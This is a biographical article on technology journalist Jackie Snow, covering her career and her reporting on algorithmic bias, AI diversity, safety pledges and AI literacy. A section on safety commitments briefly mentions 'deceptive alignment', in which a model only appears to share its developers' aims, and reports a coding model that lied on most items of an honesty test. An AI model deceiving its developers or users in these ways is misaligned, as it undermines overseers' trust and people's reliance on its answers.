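# Jackie Snow, technology journalist: career and reporting on AI

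## Education, early journalism and posts held

Jackie Snow is an American journalist who writes about technology, mainly artificial intelligence (AI). In the late 2010s she was associate editor for AI at MIT Technology Review, where she also wrote articles. She has since covered AI for The Wall Street Journal, Fast Company, Quartz and the short-lived news site The Messenger.

No outlet seems to have published a full-length profile of Snow, so the information about her education and job titles comes from author bios and job-change notices on trade sites. Writers usually supply their own bios, and outlets seldom date them. Bylines are nearly always dated, but they don't show whether the author was on staff or freelance. Most of the uncertainty about Snow's career comes from trying to match undated job titles to dated bylines.

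### Degrees and first jobs

Snow has a bachelor's degree from the University of California, San Diego, and a master's from the CUNY Graduate School of Journalism, part of the City University of New York, according to Ahmed (2023), *The Messenger hires Snow as AI/tech reporter*. That article, published by Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, has the fullest summary of her career up to 2023, though it is only a few sentences long. Her master's was in business journalism, according to *Jackie Snow*, an author bio at Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication about urban technology. Neither source gives a year for either degree.

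Ahmed also named three early posts, again without years. Snow interned at The Atlantic. She was a multimedia producer and coordinator at John Jay College, another part of the City University. There she produced, filmed and edited a massive open online course (one that anyone can join over the internet) with a Pulitzer Prize-winning author and teacher whom Ahmed did not name. She filmed some of it at historical sites across the country. She was also an associate video producer at the business magazine Fast Company.

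That order is only a reasonable guess. Internships tend to come early. Snow's bio at MIT Technology Review mentions the Fast Company job as past work, so that job came before she wrote the bio. The John Jay job could have been at almost any time before 2023, though it could naturally have ended in September 2014, when, according to Ahmed, she started freelancing.

Snow also taught multimedia classes in New York and Singapore, according to her Smart Cities Dive bio, which doesn't name the schools or give years. The newest article on the same page is from August 2017, so she probably taught the classes before then. The teaching fits the rest of her early record, which includes a good deal of filming and producing alongside any writing, and her bios from that period call her a "multimedia journalist".

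### WNYC and the Google Photos case

Snow's earliest dated work is for WNYC, the New York public radio station, and appeared a month after the date Ahmed gives for the start of her freelancing. WNYC credits her on seven items between 15 October 2014 and 30 September 2015. Most are about how people live with technology. They include a teenager's account of phones at school, a guide for parents, and a visit to a testing lab at the shopping site Etsy to find out why someone might buy six sweaters and never wear them. Two are about private space travel and feature a woman who took out a second mortgage in the hope of going.

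The item of 30 September 2015 is the closest to what Snow later wrote about. It was an episode of Note to Self, a WNYC programme hosted by Manoush Zomorodi, about a mistake by Google's photo software. WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015) tells the story through Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old Black web developer. On 28 June 2015 Alciné noticed that Google's app had begun sorting his pictures by content. It had recognised his brother's graduation, but it had labelled a series of photos of him and a friend at a concert "gorilla". Alciné told WNYC that racists had compared Black people to apes since the days of slavery, and that of all the derogatory terms the software could have produced, it had produced that one. He tweeted at Google, which dealt with the label within 14 hours.

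The case is a standard illustration of algorithmic bias, in which a computer system makes systematic errors or treats groups unequally, often because of what it learned from its data. This can happen without anyone writing a prejudiced rule. Google's app relied on machine learning, in which engineers give a program millions of examples and the program works out which patterns go with which label. If the examples are lopsided, the patterns will be too. After a later labelling failure, a Google representative told AlgorithmWatch, for its article *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, that models learn from real-world data, so even an accurate model may pick up or amplify biases in that data.

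Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the pioneers of deep learning (the many-layered kind of machine learning behind the app), raised a different problem when Zomorodi interviewed him for the episode. Even with good data, the program would still make some mistakes, and it could not distinguish the terrible ones from the harmless ones. A person can see that confusing a dog with a cat is harmless and that confusing a Black man with a gorilla is not, but that knowledge comes from history, and the photographs don't contain it. Bengio said that people would have to explain specific mistakes to the machine, using thousands or millions of examples. Zomorodi asked whether companies should be using deep learning at all. Bengio said that was their choice, but that anyone who used it had to deal with the fact that there would be mistakes. WNYC also cited mistakes by the photo site Flickr,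 which had tagged people as "animals" and concentration camps as "jungle gyms".

Google's eventual remedy suggests that Bengio was right about how hard this is. More than two years later, Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that one of the company's fixes had been to remove gorillas and some other primates from the app's vocabulary. The workaround was still in place in 2023, when The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* reported that the big technology companies still feared repeating the mistake eight years on, despite large advances in computer vision. Deleting a label prevents the insult but doesn't make the program better at recognising people.

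Neither of WNYC's pages for the episode specifies Snow's role. The station lists her only as someone who "appears in" the seven items, and the credits in WNYC Studios' *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* name no one but Zomorodi, as host, and the composers of the music. Given her training, she might have produced, filmed, researched or written the text for the web, so it would be wrong to describe the reporting as hers. The pages show only that she was working on a programme about algorithmic bias in 2015, roughly two years before she had a job covering AI. WNYC did not credit Snow when Note to Self returned to the Alciné case on 26 April 2017, in *AI Learns from Us. So It Learns Bias* (2017).

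### Smart Cities Dive and Hakai Magazine

By the summer of 2017 Snow was writing for Smart Cities Dive, which credits her with 95 articles. The most recent 25 date from the six weeks between 13 July and 24 August 2017, about four a week. If she wrote all 95 at that pace, she would have started around March, but this is only an estimate. The publication calls her a "writer", which could mean a staff member or a regular freelancer.

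The subjects are typical of a trade publication for people who run cities: parking enforcement in Los Angeles, open data policies, a prospective "night mayor" for New York, tap water and drone noise. Self-driving cars come up several times, including in an interview about Intel's laboratory for them and in reports on how they might affect parking revenue and city budgets. Only one of the 25 headlines mentions AI. That story, dated 20 July 2017, is about traffic lights in Pittsburgh and is the earliest substantial piece on AI that is certainly Snow's.

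Snow wrote a story for Smart Cities Dive about Surtrac, a system in Pittsburgh that replaces pre-programmed traffic light cycles with ones that respond to the traffic. It began as a project at Carnegie Mellon University. Pittsburgh has hills, bridges and no regular street grid, and its drivers lose 81 hours a year to traffic, according to one survey. Snow explained the system step by step. A camera or radar device at the intersection detects vehicles coming from every direction, and a computer there runs a predictive model on that data to produce a timing plan for the lights in real time. Each intersection controls only its own lights, but it coordinates with neighbouring intersections by sending them a projection of the traffic about to leave in their direction, which they use in their own plans.

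She then covered what a city official would want to know, perhaps reflecting her business journalism degree. Wiring an intersection cost about $20,000. The 2012 pilot covered 12 busy intersections. By 2017 Surtrac was running at 50, and a Federal Highway Administration grant was to pay for another 150. Atlanta was due to get the system at 25 intersections and Beverly Hills at 15. The team behind Surtrac estimated that it had cut travel time by 25%, braking by 30% and idling by more than 40% where it was running.

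Those figures need care because the team had a company to promote. The project had become a business, Rapid Flow Technologies, in 2015, headed by the Carnegie Mellon robotics professor Steve Smith. Snow attributed the estimates to the team in the body of the story. The 25% cut appears as fact in the headline, but she may not have written it, since editors often write headlines. She also consulted an outsider, Aleksander Stevanovic, who directed a traffic laboratory at Florida Atlantic University. He called Surtrac one of the best systems "in theory", but wanted it tested at at least six more sites with different traffic patterns, such as places with longer blocks and faster cars.

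The most interesting passage is about pedestrians, whom the designers had forgotten. After the pilot, Smith's team could see that cars were moving better, but they soon heard from people on foot. The designers had built the system around the vehicles they were measuring, which left pedestrians waiting. The team added a maximum waiting time for pedestrians at the lights, and people at Carnegie Mellon were working on a phone app for those with disabilities who need longer to cross. The problem differs from the algorithmic bias in the Google case because the system hadn't learned from skewed data.

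The ending is weaker. Smith had run a simulation in which cars that shared their routes with the lights moved through the network 20% faster, and had not yet seen the benefits level off as Surtrac spread. Snow concluded from this that traffic could one day be "a thing of the past in Pittsburgh". She may have meant this lightly, but the system was expanding to only 200 of the city's more than 600 intersections. Her evidence was its makers' own estimates and one simulation, and Stevanovic's reservations a few paragraphs earlier weigh against her conclusion.

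Snow also wrote occasionally for Hakai Magazine, a Canadian publication about coasts and the people and animals that live on them. Hakai Magazine's *Jackie Snow* lists ten pieces of 500 to 850 words each, published between 17 June 2015 and 5 August 2020. By far the longest gap between pieces ran from 21 September 2017 to 22 August 2019, and all the known articles from her time at MIT Technology Review appeared during it. A full-time job would explain the gap, but the gap alone is weak evidence that she had one.

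### Dating the MIT Technology Review post

Snow was the magazine's associate editor for artificial intelligence, according to her undated staff bio, *Jackie Snow*. In it, she described her beat as where AI is, where it is going and "what's wrong with the hype around the technology", and promised stories with no "Terminator" in them.

The dates of Snow's time as associate editor for AI at MIT Technology Review are harder to establish. Her last listed articles for Smart Cities Dive are from 24 August 2017, and her earliest known byline at MIT Technology Review is from 7 November 2017, on an article about fake video. If she was on staff by then, she started between those dates, but she could have written the article as a freelancer. MIT Technology Review published her article on women in AI on 9 January 2018. The next day, Scherlund (2018), in *The AI World Will Listen to These Women in 2018*,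 reposted part of it on a blog and identified her as the associate editor for AI, which is the earliest firmly dated mention of the title.

The date Snow left the magazine is less certain. Her latest known article there is an interview with the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, published on 14 February (MIT Technology Review, 2018). The only later evidence is an undated staff list, MIT Technology Review's *Our Team*, which includes Karen Hao as senior reporter for AI and Will Douglas Heaven as senior editor for AI, but not Snow. She had evidently left by the time the magazine posted it. Her bylines alone prove a little over three months of work for the magazine, from November 2017 to February 2018, but the post may well have lasted longer.

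Ahmed's notice can't be right on this point as it stands. Ahmed writes that Snow has freelanced "since September 2014" and "previously" worked at MIT Technology Review and Fast Company. Read literally, that would put her at MIT Technology Review before the autumn of 2014, about three years too early. Most likely, Snow freelanced from September 2014 onward, during and between her staff jobs, and Ahmed presented overlapping work as consecutive. That would also explain why the notice omits WNYC, Smart Cities Dive and Hakai, since work for them could have counted as freelancing. This explanation is not certain, but it requires only a small error in a short notice, while the alternative requires the magazine's own dates to be wrong.

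### The Messenger and the return to freelancing

On 22 June 2023, Ahmed reported that Snow had joined the staff of The Messenger as an artificial intelligence and tech reporter.

The Messenger was a few weeks old when it hired Snow. Jimmy Finkelstein, a media executive, had launched it in spring 2023 with $50 million and 175 journalists in New York, Washington and Los Angeles, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Shoot The Messenger* (2024). Finkelstein bet that many readers would come for centrist news on everything from politics to sport. A fair number did visit, but advertising and event sponsorships came nowhere near paying for the newsroom. The company forecast more than $100 million in revenue for 2024, but at the end of 2023 it had taken in $3 million and had less than $2 million of its funding left. In October 2023, about four months after Snow's hiring, the company's former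 president warned employees that the cash was running out.

On 31 January 2024, Finkelstein wrote to staff that the site was closing "effective immediately", after he had tried for weeks to raise more capital. Axios' *The Messenger is shutting down* (2024) includes his full memo. About 300 people lost their jobs, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Journalism’s apocalyptic January ends with sudden shutdown of The Messenger* (2024). If Snow stayed until the last day, she worked there for a little over seven months.

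Five weeks later she was on the programme of South by Southwest (SXSW), the annual technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. SXSW's *Jackie Snow* lists her as "Freelance Journalist, The Wall Street Journal" in a one-hour session on 8 March 2024, which the University of Texas at Austin presented. The Journal was an old client rather than a new employer. Snow's bio at Smart Cities Dive had already listed it among the places that had published her. She had returned to freelancing, which she had apparently done on and off since 2014. By June 2025 her byline was appearing regularly at the business news site Quartz, as the index in QOSHE's *Jackie Snow* shows.

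## Articles for MIT Technology Review

### What Snow promised to cover

Snow's four-sentence staff bio at MIT Technology Review seems to be the most direct account she has given of her approach to AI. Among other things, she promised to take on hype and to leave out the Terminator.

A reporter covering hype has to check whether a company's system works outside the demonstration, and for whom, usually by calling someone with no stake in the answer. AI hype can come from companies that exaggerate what their products do, or from newspapers that exaggerate how close machines are to turning against people.

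The Terminator, the killer android of the 1984 film, belongs to the second kind. Snow may have meant only that she would avoid a worn-out image, or she may also have thought that talk of machines wiping out humanity was hype. The bio doesn't make clear which. People who take that risk seriously often dislike the Terminator too, because they worry about a capable system pursuing the wrong goal, which needn't involve hatred of humans. Snow didn't mention long-term risk, and her promise to cover where AI is headed leaves room for it, so one joke isn't enough evidence to count her as a sceptic.

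Her colleagues Will Knight and Karen Hao were blunter in January 2019, when they contrasted killer robots with "six real AI dangers" in a headline listed in an index of MIT Technology Review stories. Three days later Hao reported on a public opinion study in which Americans expected human-level AI to do more harm than good, so the magazine still covered the subject. Snow's own articles from early 2018 are mostly about the present.

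### Women in charge of AI organisations

The earliest of these articles is *The AI World Will Listen to These Women in 2018*, which Scherlund reposted. MIT Technology Review's tag page lists it under Snow's byline.

Snow began by cautioning that one year would not undo decades of discrimination in computer science. In the year just ended, women had reported sexual harassment across Silicon Valley, and a Google engineer had circulated a memo arguing that women were biologically less adept at programming. AI researchers also faced harassment allegations and complaints about inappropriate jokes at parties around NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the field's main conferences.

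According to diversity reports Snow cited, women made up 20% of engineers at Google and Facebook and a smaller share at Uber. For machine learning she gave 13.5%, from a Fast Company article by Hanna Wallach, an AI researcher who cofounded the Women in Machine Learning conference. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers all engineers at particular companies, while the second covers a whole field. Snow didn't explain how the 13.5% was calculated. But even if either figure were far off, women would still be a small minority.

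Snow saw reason for optimism in three new organisations that had serious backing and were headed by women. The first was the Partnership on AI (Snow called it the "Partnership for AI"), a consortium whose members included Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. It aimed to develop good practice and improve public understanding of AI, and it had just hired Terah Lyons, who had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House, as executive director. The second was AI Now, a research institute at New York University that Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google had launched the previous autumn. The third was AI4ALL, a nonprofit that ran summer programmes at Stanford and Berkeley to teach AI to high school students. It was about to expand to four more universities with funding from Melinda Gates, focusing on female, minority and low-income students.

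AI Now's work came closest to a problem Snow had already come across in Pittsburgh, where the designers of the Surtrac traffic lights had measured cars and forgotten pedestrians. The institute wanted engineers to work closely with the people who would use their systems, so that researchers building a medical tool, for example, would consult doctors. Snow thought this would steer AI towards problems that needed solving, rather than only those that occur to programmers. She seldom argued in her own voice in these articles, but she did here, and Gebru made a similar argument to her five weeks later.

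Snow examined the Partnership's funding less closely. Companies that build and sell AI were paying for the group, and she treated this only as a source of influence, writing that it was "poised to help shape policy". She didn't ask whether it could recommend rules its funders disliked. The omission is odd for a reporter who had promised to examine hype, though the article is short and mostly about who was in charge.

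Olga Russakovsky, a computer vision researcher and cofounder of AI4ALL, was unsure whether 2018 would be much better for women in AI. She was the only person Snow quoted from an interview for the article, and the magazine had profiled her as one of its young innovators the previous August. Russakovsky pointed out that half of AI4ALL's board were men, which made it "the outlier". Snow explained Russakovsky's caution by writing that a few white men in the San Francisco area still held a lot more power than someone running a nonprofit. Russakovsky was hopeful about the students she saw each summer and expected change to come with them.

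That timetable is hard to reconcile with a headline about 2018. One of the women, Whittaker, did make herself heard that year, though in a way Snow hadn't described, as a core organiser of the walkouts in which Google employees protested against the company's handling of sexual harassment.

### Virginia Eubanks on automated welfare

After writing about the people who build AI, Snow wrote about people who have little choice about living with it. *Algorithms are Making American Inequality Worse*, published on 26 January 2018, covered Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, a new book about technology and poverty in the United States. Eubanks lists the article in the press coverage on her website, with Snow's name and the date.

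Eubanks built the book around three cases: welfare reform software in Indiana, a system that unified homelessness services in Los Angeles, and a model for predicting child abuse in Pennsylvania. Some went worse than others, and the reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, thought Indiana's had gone terribly.

The passage from Snow's article that Eubanks reproduces starts with poorhouses, where American authorities once housed people who couldn't support themselves. According to the passage, the "punitive and moralistic view of poverty" behind poorhouses persists in the software that now helps decide who gets assistance. The software can make services harder to get, and applicants have to hand over a lot of personal information. This reads like Snow's summary of Eubanks's book, so the opinions are best treated as Eubanks's.

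Google Photos made a mistake that nobody at Google wanted, but the welfare systems Eubanks criticized can do harm even when they work exactly as intended, if their designers meant them to ration help or catch people out. A reasonable argument for such systems is that caseworkers have prejudices too, and software might restrain them. Eubanks told The Brian Lehrer Show, a radio programme, on 29 January that automation moves discretion from caseworkers to the economists, data analysts and programmers who build the system, and who she said bring biases of their own.

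The same day, ABC Australia reported that she wanted designers to ask whether the system increases the self-determination of poor and working people, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who weren't poor. Designers can't answer either question by making the software more accurate.

Snow covered the book fairly early, but Gizmodo, The New Republic and the New York Daily News had all covered it on 23 January, and Vox, the Financial Times, The Atlantic and NPR followed within four weeks. Her decision to cover it is therefore only modest evidence that the subject interested her personally.

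### The interview with Timnit Gebru

The longest of these articles, *We’re in a diversity crisis* (2018), is an interview in which Snow asked the computer scientist Timnit Gebru five questions. Gebru was then working in a Microsoft research group on fairness and ethics in AI, and had cofounded Black in AI, an organisation for Black researchers.

The opening question was about how a lack of diversity distorts AI, and computer vision in particular. Gebru's answer was mostly about what researchers choose to study. People tend to think a problem is important when it affects them. If a problem affects only people they never meet, they may not know it exists. A field that draws its researchers from a narrow group will therefore neglect problems that most of the world faces, even if they are all well-meaning and competent.

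Snow then asked whether there were ways to counteract bias in systems. Gebru again began with people, saying that a team needs members with a "social sense of how things are". Yoshua Bengio had made a related point when he explained that Google Photos couldn't tell a terrible mistake from a harmless one. Someone has to supply that knowledge, and a team without it may not realise it is missing.

The technical part of her answer was that developers should collect varied data, label it by characteristics such as race, gender and age, train a model on it, and then test the model separately on each subgroup, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose someone tests a face recognition program on photographs of 900 light-skinned people and 100 dark-skinned people. If the program is correct for 99% of the first group and 70% of the second, its overall score is still about 96%.

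Gebru had just done a study of this kind with Joy Buolamwini of MIT. *Gender Shades* (2018) tested commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The error rate reached about 35% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men. The New York Times had covered the results five days before Snow's interview appeared. They would have been the obvious example for a question about computer vision, but neither Snow nor Gebru mentioned them in the published version.

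Gebru told Snow that testing has limits because no data set can perfectly sample the whole world. She was therefore working on a way to get companies to publish more about their data sets and models: the recommended uses, the pitfalls and the extent of any bias. At the time, a start-up that put a ready-made data set or model into a product might have no idea what was wrong with it, a situation Gebru compared to the Wild West.

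Gebru and several colleagues set out this proposal for data in *Datasheets for Datasets*, which borrows from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their performance and use. Gebru knew the practice well because she had designed audio circuitry at Apple. In 2019 she, Margaret Mitchell and seven others published *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed similar documentation for trained models. A model card includes the model's intended uses and its test results for different groups, so it combines the documentation Gebru described to Snow with the subgroup testing. AI companies now commonly publish model cards, though they largely decide for themselves how much to disclose.

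She also wanted guidelines on when to use machine learning. She thought people probably shouldn't use it yet for some tasks, and that for others the model should have to meet a minimum accuracy and be fair in a specified way. This demands more than documentation, because someone has to set the minimum and choose a measure of fairness, and a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

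Snow's third question was about Gebru's earlier research, which had used Google Street View images to estimate the make-up of American neighbourhoods. The program identified cars in the pictures, and the researchers used them to infer things like income, race, education and voting patterns. Gebru saw a use for this in countries that can't afford to send census workers door to door. But she also saw that it could assist surveillance, and that bias in the images would carry over into the estimates. She told Snow that these worries led her to study fairness.

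The Correspondent's *Algorithms that run our lives are racist and sexist* gives a different account of the same turn. In 2016 Gebru read an investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, into software used in Broward County, Florida, to predict whether people under arrest would reoffend. The software had wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. The two accounts are compatible, since the investigation could easily have made her see her own project differently.

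Snow then asked Gebru about a forthcoming conference on fairness and transparency, which Gebru was helping to steer as a committee member. Gebru said machine learning researchers couldn't solve the problem of bias alone. She said anyone studying bias in health care, for instance, should ask health professionals where it might arise before designing a technical remedy. AI Now held the same position.

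Gebru's most personal answer was to the last question, about her experience of working in AI. She loved the work but found it very difficult to be a Black woman in the field. At NIPS in 2016 she heard an attendance estimate of 8,500 and counted six Black people. She remembered "literally panicking", because AI was starting to affect every part of society and companies' talk about diversity didn't match what they did. The figures in The Correspondent are different, with four other Black people among about 5,000 attendees. One person's count is bound to be rough, but her argument holds with either set of figures: six in 8,500 is 0.07%, and five in 5,000, with Gebru included, is 0.1%.

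Snow's short, open questions gave Gebru room to explain, but Snow never challenged an answer. A narrow group of researchers plausibly picks narrow problems, but it would have been worth asking how much a more varied group would reduce bias in a given product. A diverse team can still inherit a skewed data set, and managers can require a uniform team to run subgroup tests. Gebru might have replied that someone first has to think of which subgroups to test.

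### Risk scores and search results

Snow had been writing about bias since the previous autumn. On 7 November 2017, the same day as her article on fake video, she also reported on a way to examine "black box" algorithms, which outsiders can't easily inspect because they are too complicated or a company keeps them secret. *New Research Aims to Solve the Problem of AI Bias* (2017) covers work by Sarah Tan, then at Microsoft, and her colleagues on two programs that produce risk scores. One belonged to LendingClub, which arranged loans between individuals. The other was COMPAS, Northpointe's software for predicting reoffending, which ProPublica had investigated.

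The researchers built two models for each program. The first imitated the black box, producing a risk score from the same sort of data. They trained the second on actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, to find out which variables mattered. If a variable matters in the second model but not in the first, the black box is probably ignoring it.

The method, applied to LendingClub's loans from 2007 to 2011, suggested that the company ignored the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. Ignoring income might make sense, since borrowers report it themselves and can lie, but ignoring the purpose makes less sense because loans for small businesses are much riskier than loans for weddings. Northpointe said COMPAS did not use race, but an algorithm can pick up racial bias from facts that correlate with race, such as a home address. The researchers agreed with ProPublica that COMPAS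 was probably biased for some racial and age groups. Snow acknowledged that the imitations relied on educated guesses. Brendan O'Connor, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, told her that imitating a system was still a reasonable approach when the company wouldn't explain it.

In MIT Technology Review's *Bias already exists in search engine results* (2018), Snow interviewed Safiya Noble, a communications professor at the University of Southern California, about *Algorithms of Oppression*, her book on search engines. Noble had once searched Google for "black girls", hoping to find things her nieces would like, and got pages dominated by pornography. She told Snow that search engines work well for finding the nearest Starbucks but badly for complicated subjects like identity, and that the public trusts them for both.

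Snow asked whether there was a better remedy than suppressing certain results. Noble wanted Google to admit that its results were subjective and to show users how people manipulated them. Pornography no longer appeared on the first page of results for Black girls, but searches for Latina and Asian girls still produced highly sexualised results. Like the deletion of the "gorilla" label, the change addressed the case that had caused embarrassment. Noble expected AI to make such problems harder to correct because the data used in a system would be less clear. The documentation that Gebru proposed would help clarify this.

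### Subjects and sources

The January article, the piece on Eubanks's book and the interviews with Gebru and Noble all feature women who study technology's effects on society or want to change who builds it. Several worked for the companies whose technology was at issue: Gebru and Crawford for Microsoft, Whittaker for Google. Their jobs could be precarious. Gebru moved to Google later in 2018 and helped lead its AI ethics team, but lost that job in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, while Gebru maintains that the company fired her.

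Neither the January article nor the Gebru interview includes a company spokesperson, so nobody from Google, Facebook or Uber explains why so few of their engineers are women. Snow also did not test a company's claims about a product in either piece, although her bio would suggest that kind of story. She came closer in her report on black-box algorithms, where she compared Northpointe's statement about race with independent research.

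Snow may well have written other articles like it. She wrote about four articles a week at Smart Cities Dive, and even at one a week she would have written about 14 for MIT Technology Review between November and February. The known articles are also not a random sample. Eubanks had a reason to keep a record of the article about her book, and people had a reason to look up an early interview with Gebru after she became famous. No one would have had a similar reason to preserve an article about a new chip, so algorithmic bias and diversity may well have been a smaller part of Snow's work than they now appear.

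## Reporting for The Wall Street Journal, The Messenger, Fast Company and Quartz

### The Wall Street Journal and The Messenger

In August 2020 Snow wrote for The Wall Street Journal about AI that spots counterfeit goods for online sellers. In February 2021 she wrote for the paper about open-source conservation sensors, which anyone can build or alter because their designs are published.

Her work for The Messenger is harder to trace because the company took its website down when it closed, and no AI article she wrote for it is known. The site hired her a month before the White House announced, in July 2023, that leading AI companies had promised to test their systems before releasing them. Less than two years later, Snow wrote about companies backing away from such promises.

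### The watchdog and the safety pledges

The White House promises were voluntary safety commitments, which are public promises, not required by law, about testing or limiting AI systems. Governments obtained another set at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks from their most capable models by the next summit, in February 2025. A company can usually withdraw such a promise, sometimes just by editing a web page. Someone has to save the old version and compare it with the new one to catch the change.

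Fast Company published Snow's "This watchdog is tracking how AI firms are quietly backing off their safety pledges" on 26 March 2025, according to QOSHE. The watchdog is most likely the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks policy changes at AI companies and publishes its analyses on its Watchtower dashboard. Three months later, Snow cited the group's count of changes in a Quartz article.

Tyler Johnston, executive director of The Midas Project, applies the tactics of animal rights watchdogs to AI companies, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, which also covers OpenAI's subpoenas against nonprofit critics. The project's first major campaign was against Cognition, a start-up that makes autonomous coding agents and had told the public almost nothing about safety. The Midas Project is a pressure group,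 so it has a reason to count policy changes generously, but anyone with both versions of a policy can check its claims about what changed.

Five weeks before Snow's article appeared, The Midas Project released a report on the Seoul commitments. The report concluded that companies had fallen short but also found strengths, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published policies that covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the risk of "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Johnston called the commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and wanted the signatories to follow through.

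Snow reported in Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* that by June 2025 the project had documented about 30 significant changes to companies' ethical guidelines since 2023. OpenAI, for example, had dropped "impact-driven" from its list of values and added "AGI focus", referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Google had changed its safety framework to suggest that it would follow the guidelines only if competitors adopted similar ones. OpenAI and others had also reversed their bans on military uses.

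Google's change is more serious than OpenAI's, because if every company waits for the others to act, none of them has to. A list of staff values doesn't commit a company to much, so OpenAI's rewrite of its list is better evidence of its priorities than of its safeguards. Snow included no reply from either company, but Google could have argued that a company that restrains itself alone may fall behind less careful ones.

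Anthropic later made roughly that argument about its own policy. In 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models were unsafe. In *The end of voluntary pauses*, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Transformer that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had happened.

A company can also keep a rule but argue that it doesn't apply, which comparing old and new versions of a web page wouldn't reveal. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply to coding models. Model Republic objected that the risk of losing control is arguably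 greater with models that act for themselves, as coding agents do.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, said that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios covered the institute's report in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

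### AI literacy

Snow's other AI article for Fast Company that winter, published on 12 February 2025, covered "AI literacy", the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and judge when not to use it. Government Technology's *Universities, Employers Increasingly Insist on AI Literacy* appears to be a reprint of it. It credits Fast Company without naming an author, but the subject and date match.

The article begins with Apple's AI-written news alerts, which had falsely reported that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the feature. Maria De-Arteaga, an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin, blamed companies for using models for unsuitable tasks. In a 2024 study, chatbots got academic citations wrong between 30% and 90% of the time.

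De-Arteaga went further and suggested that such "hallucinations" may be fundamental to how the models work. She cited the conclusion of an OpenAI paper that well-calibrated language models must hallucinate. (A model is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often things turn out to be true.) According to the article, researchers acknowledge that hallucinations are inevitable. That is too strong, because a system that declines to answer when its confidence is low can avoid many of these mistakes, although users may find it less helpful.

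The article explains two new laws. California required schools to teach AI literacy, including how developers train AI systems and how those systems can affect privacy. The European Union's AI Act placed a duty on companies from 2 February 2025, not 5 February as the article states. That duty is also looser than the "AI literacy programs" the article describes. Providers and users of AI systems must take measures to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, as AISO Learn explains, but the law sets no hours or curriculum. Supervision was not due to start until August 2026, so companies ran little risk by doing the minimum before then.

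The article cites marketing research which found that people who understand AI less are more likely to embrace it, because it seems almost magical to them. The researchers pointed out that companies might benefit from aiming their products at such people. If the finding holds, teaching people about AI could make some of them want it less, which is awkward for companies that both sell AI and teach it. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Intel and others were offering courses or certificates. De-Arteaga asked who should do the teaching, since "Meta and Google would love to be teaching you their view of AI".

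Google was also paying $1 million for a project at the City University of New York, where Snow had trained as a journalist. Over three years, 75 professors were to develop ways of teaching AI literacy in their own subjects. Luke Waltzer, who led the project, stressed that AI's adoption was not inevitable and that students should learn about its effects on labour and the environment. That doesn't sound like Google's marketing, but the article would have been better if Snow had put De-Arteaga's question to him. Waltzer compared the hype around generative AI with the earlier excitement about massive open online courses, one of which Snow had helped to make at John Jay College.

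The practical advice is to try AI first on a subject you know well. A programmer, for example, can spot bugs in AI-written code that a beginner would miss.

### Contributing editor at Quartz

Most of Snow's known work from 2025 appeared in Quartz, which published more than 40 items under her name in the first half of the year, counting some articles twice because they ran in two versions. She signed one "Contributing Editor", a title American publications commonly give to regular outside writers. She was also selling articles to Fast Company in the same months, so she was probably a freelancer with a steady arrangement, though some outlets use the title for part-time staff.

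Her main work under that arrangement seems to have been the *Weekend Brief*, a newsletter for paying members. Each Saturday issue analysed one big news story, and a version usually appeared on Quartz's website the following Monday. The newsletter's archive shows that Snow wrote eleven consecutive issues from 1 February to 12 April 2025. Only four were plainly about AI, and the others covered subjects such as supersonic flight, trade wars and an airline that had built a hotel. She also wrote a daily newsletter from the World Economic Forum in Davos that January. Her beat at MIT Technology Review had been AI, but at Quartz it was closer to general business, with AI as the year's biggest business story.

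### DeepSeek and the missing moat

The first of the eleven issues is the best example of Snow arguing a case of her own. It was about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap, capable models had just set off a fall in American technology shares. The website's headline was "DeepSeek ended Silicon Valley's AI advantage. That's a good thing", and the Quartz article argues the same point.

Snow claimed that American AI companies had no "moat", a business term for an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. She took the word from a Google memo leaked in May 2023, in which an employee predicted that companies wouldn't pay for AI when good open-source models were free. She wrote that DeepSeek had proved Google "prophetic", which is generous to Google because the memo was one employee's opinion.

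Her main evidence was cost. DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. DeepSeek had used about 2,000 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls on China. These chips exchange data more slowly than the ones American companies use, which is a serious handicap when thousands must work on one model. DeepSeek had then released R1, which works through problems step by step and matched OpenAI's comparable systems. Investors concluded that AI companies might need fewer expensive chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, a record.

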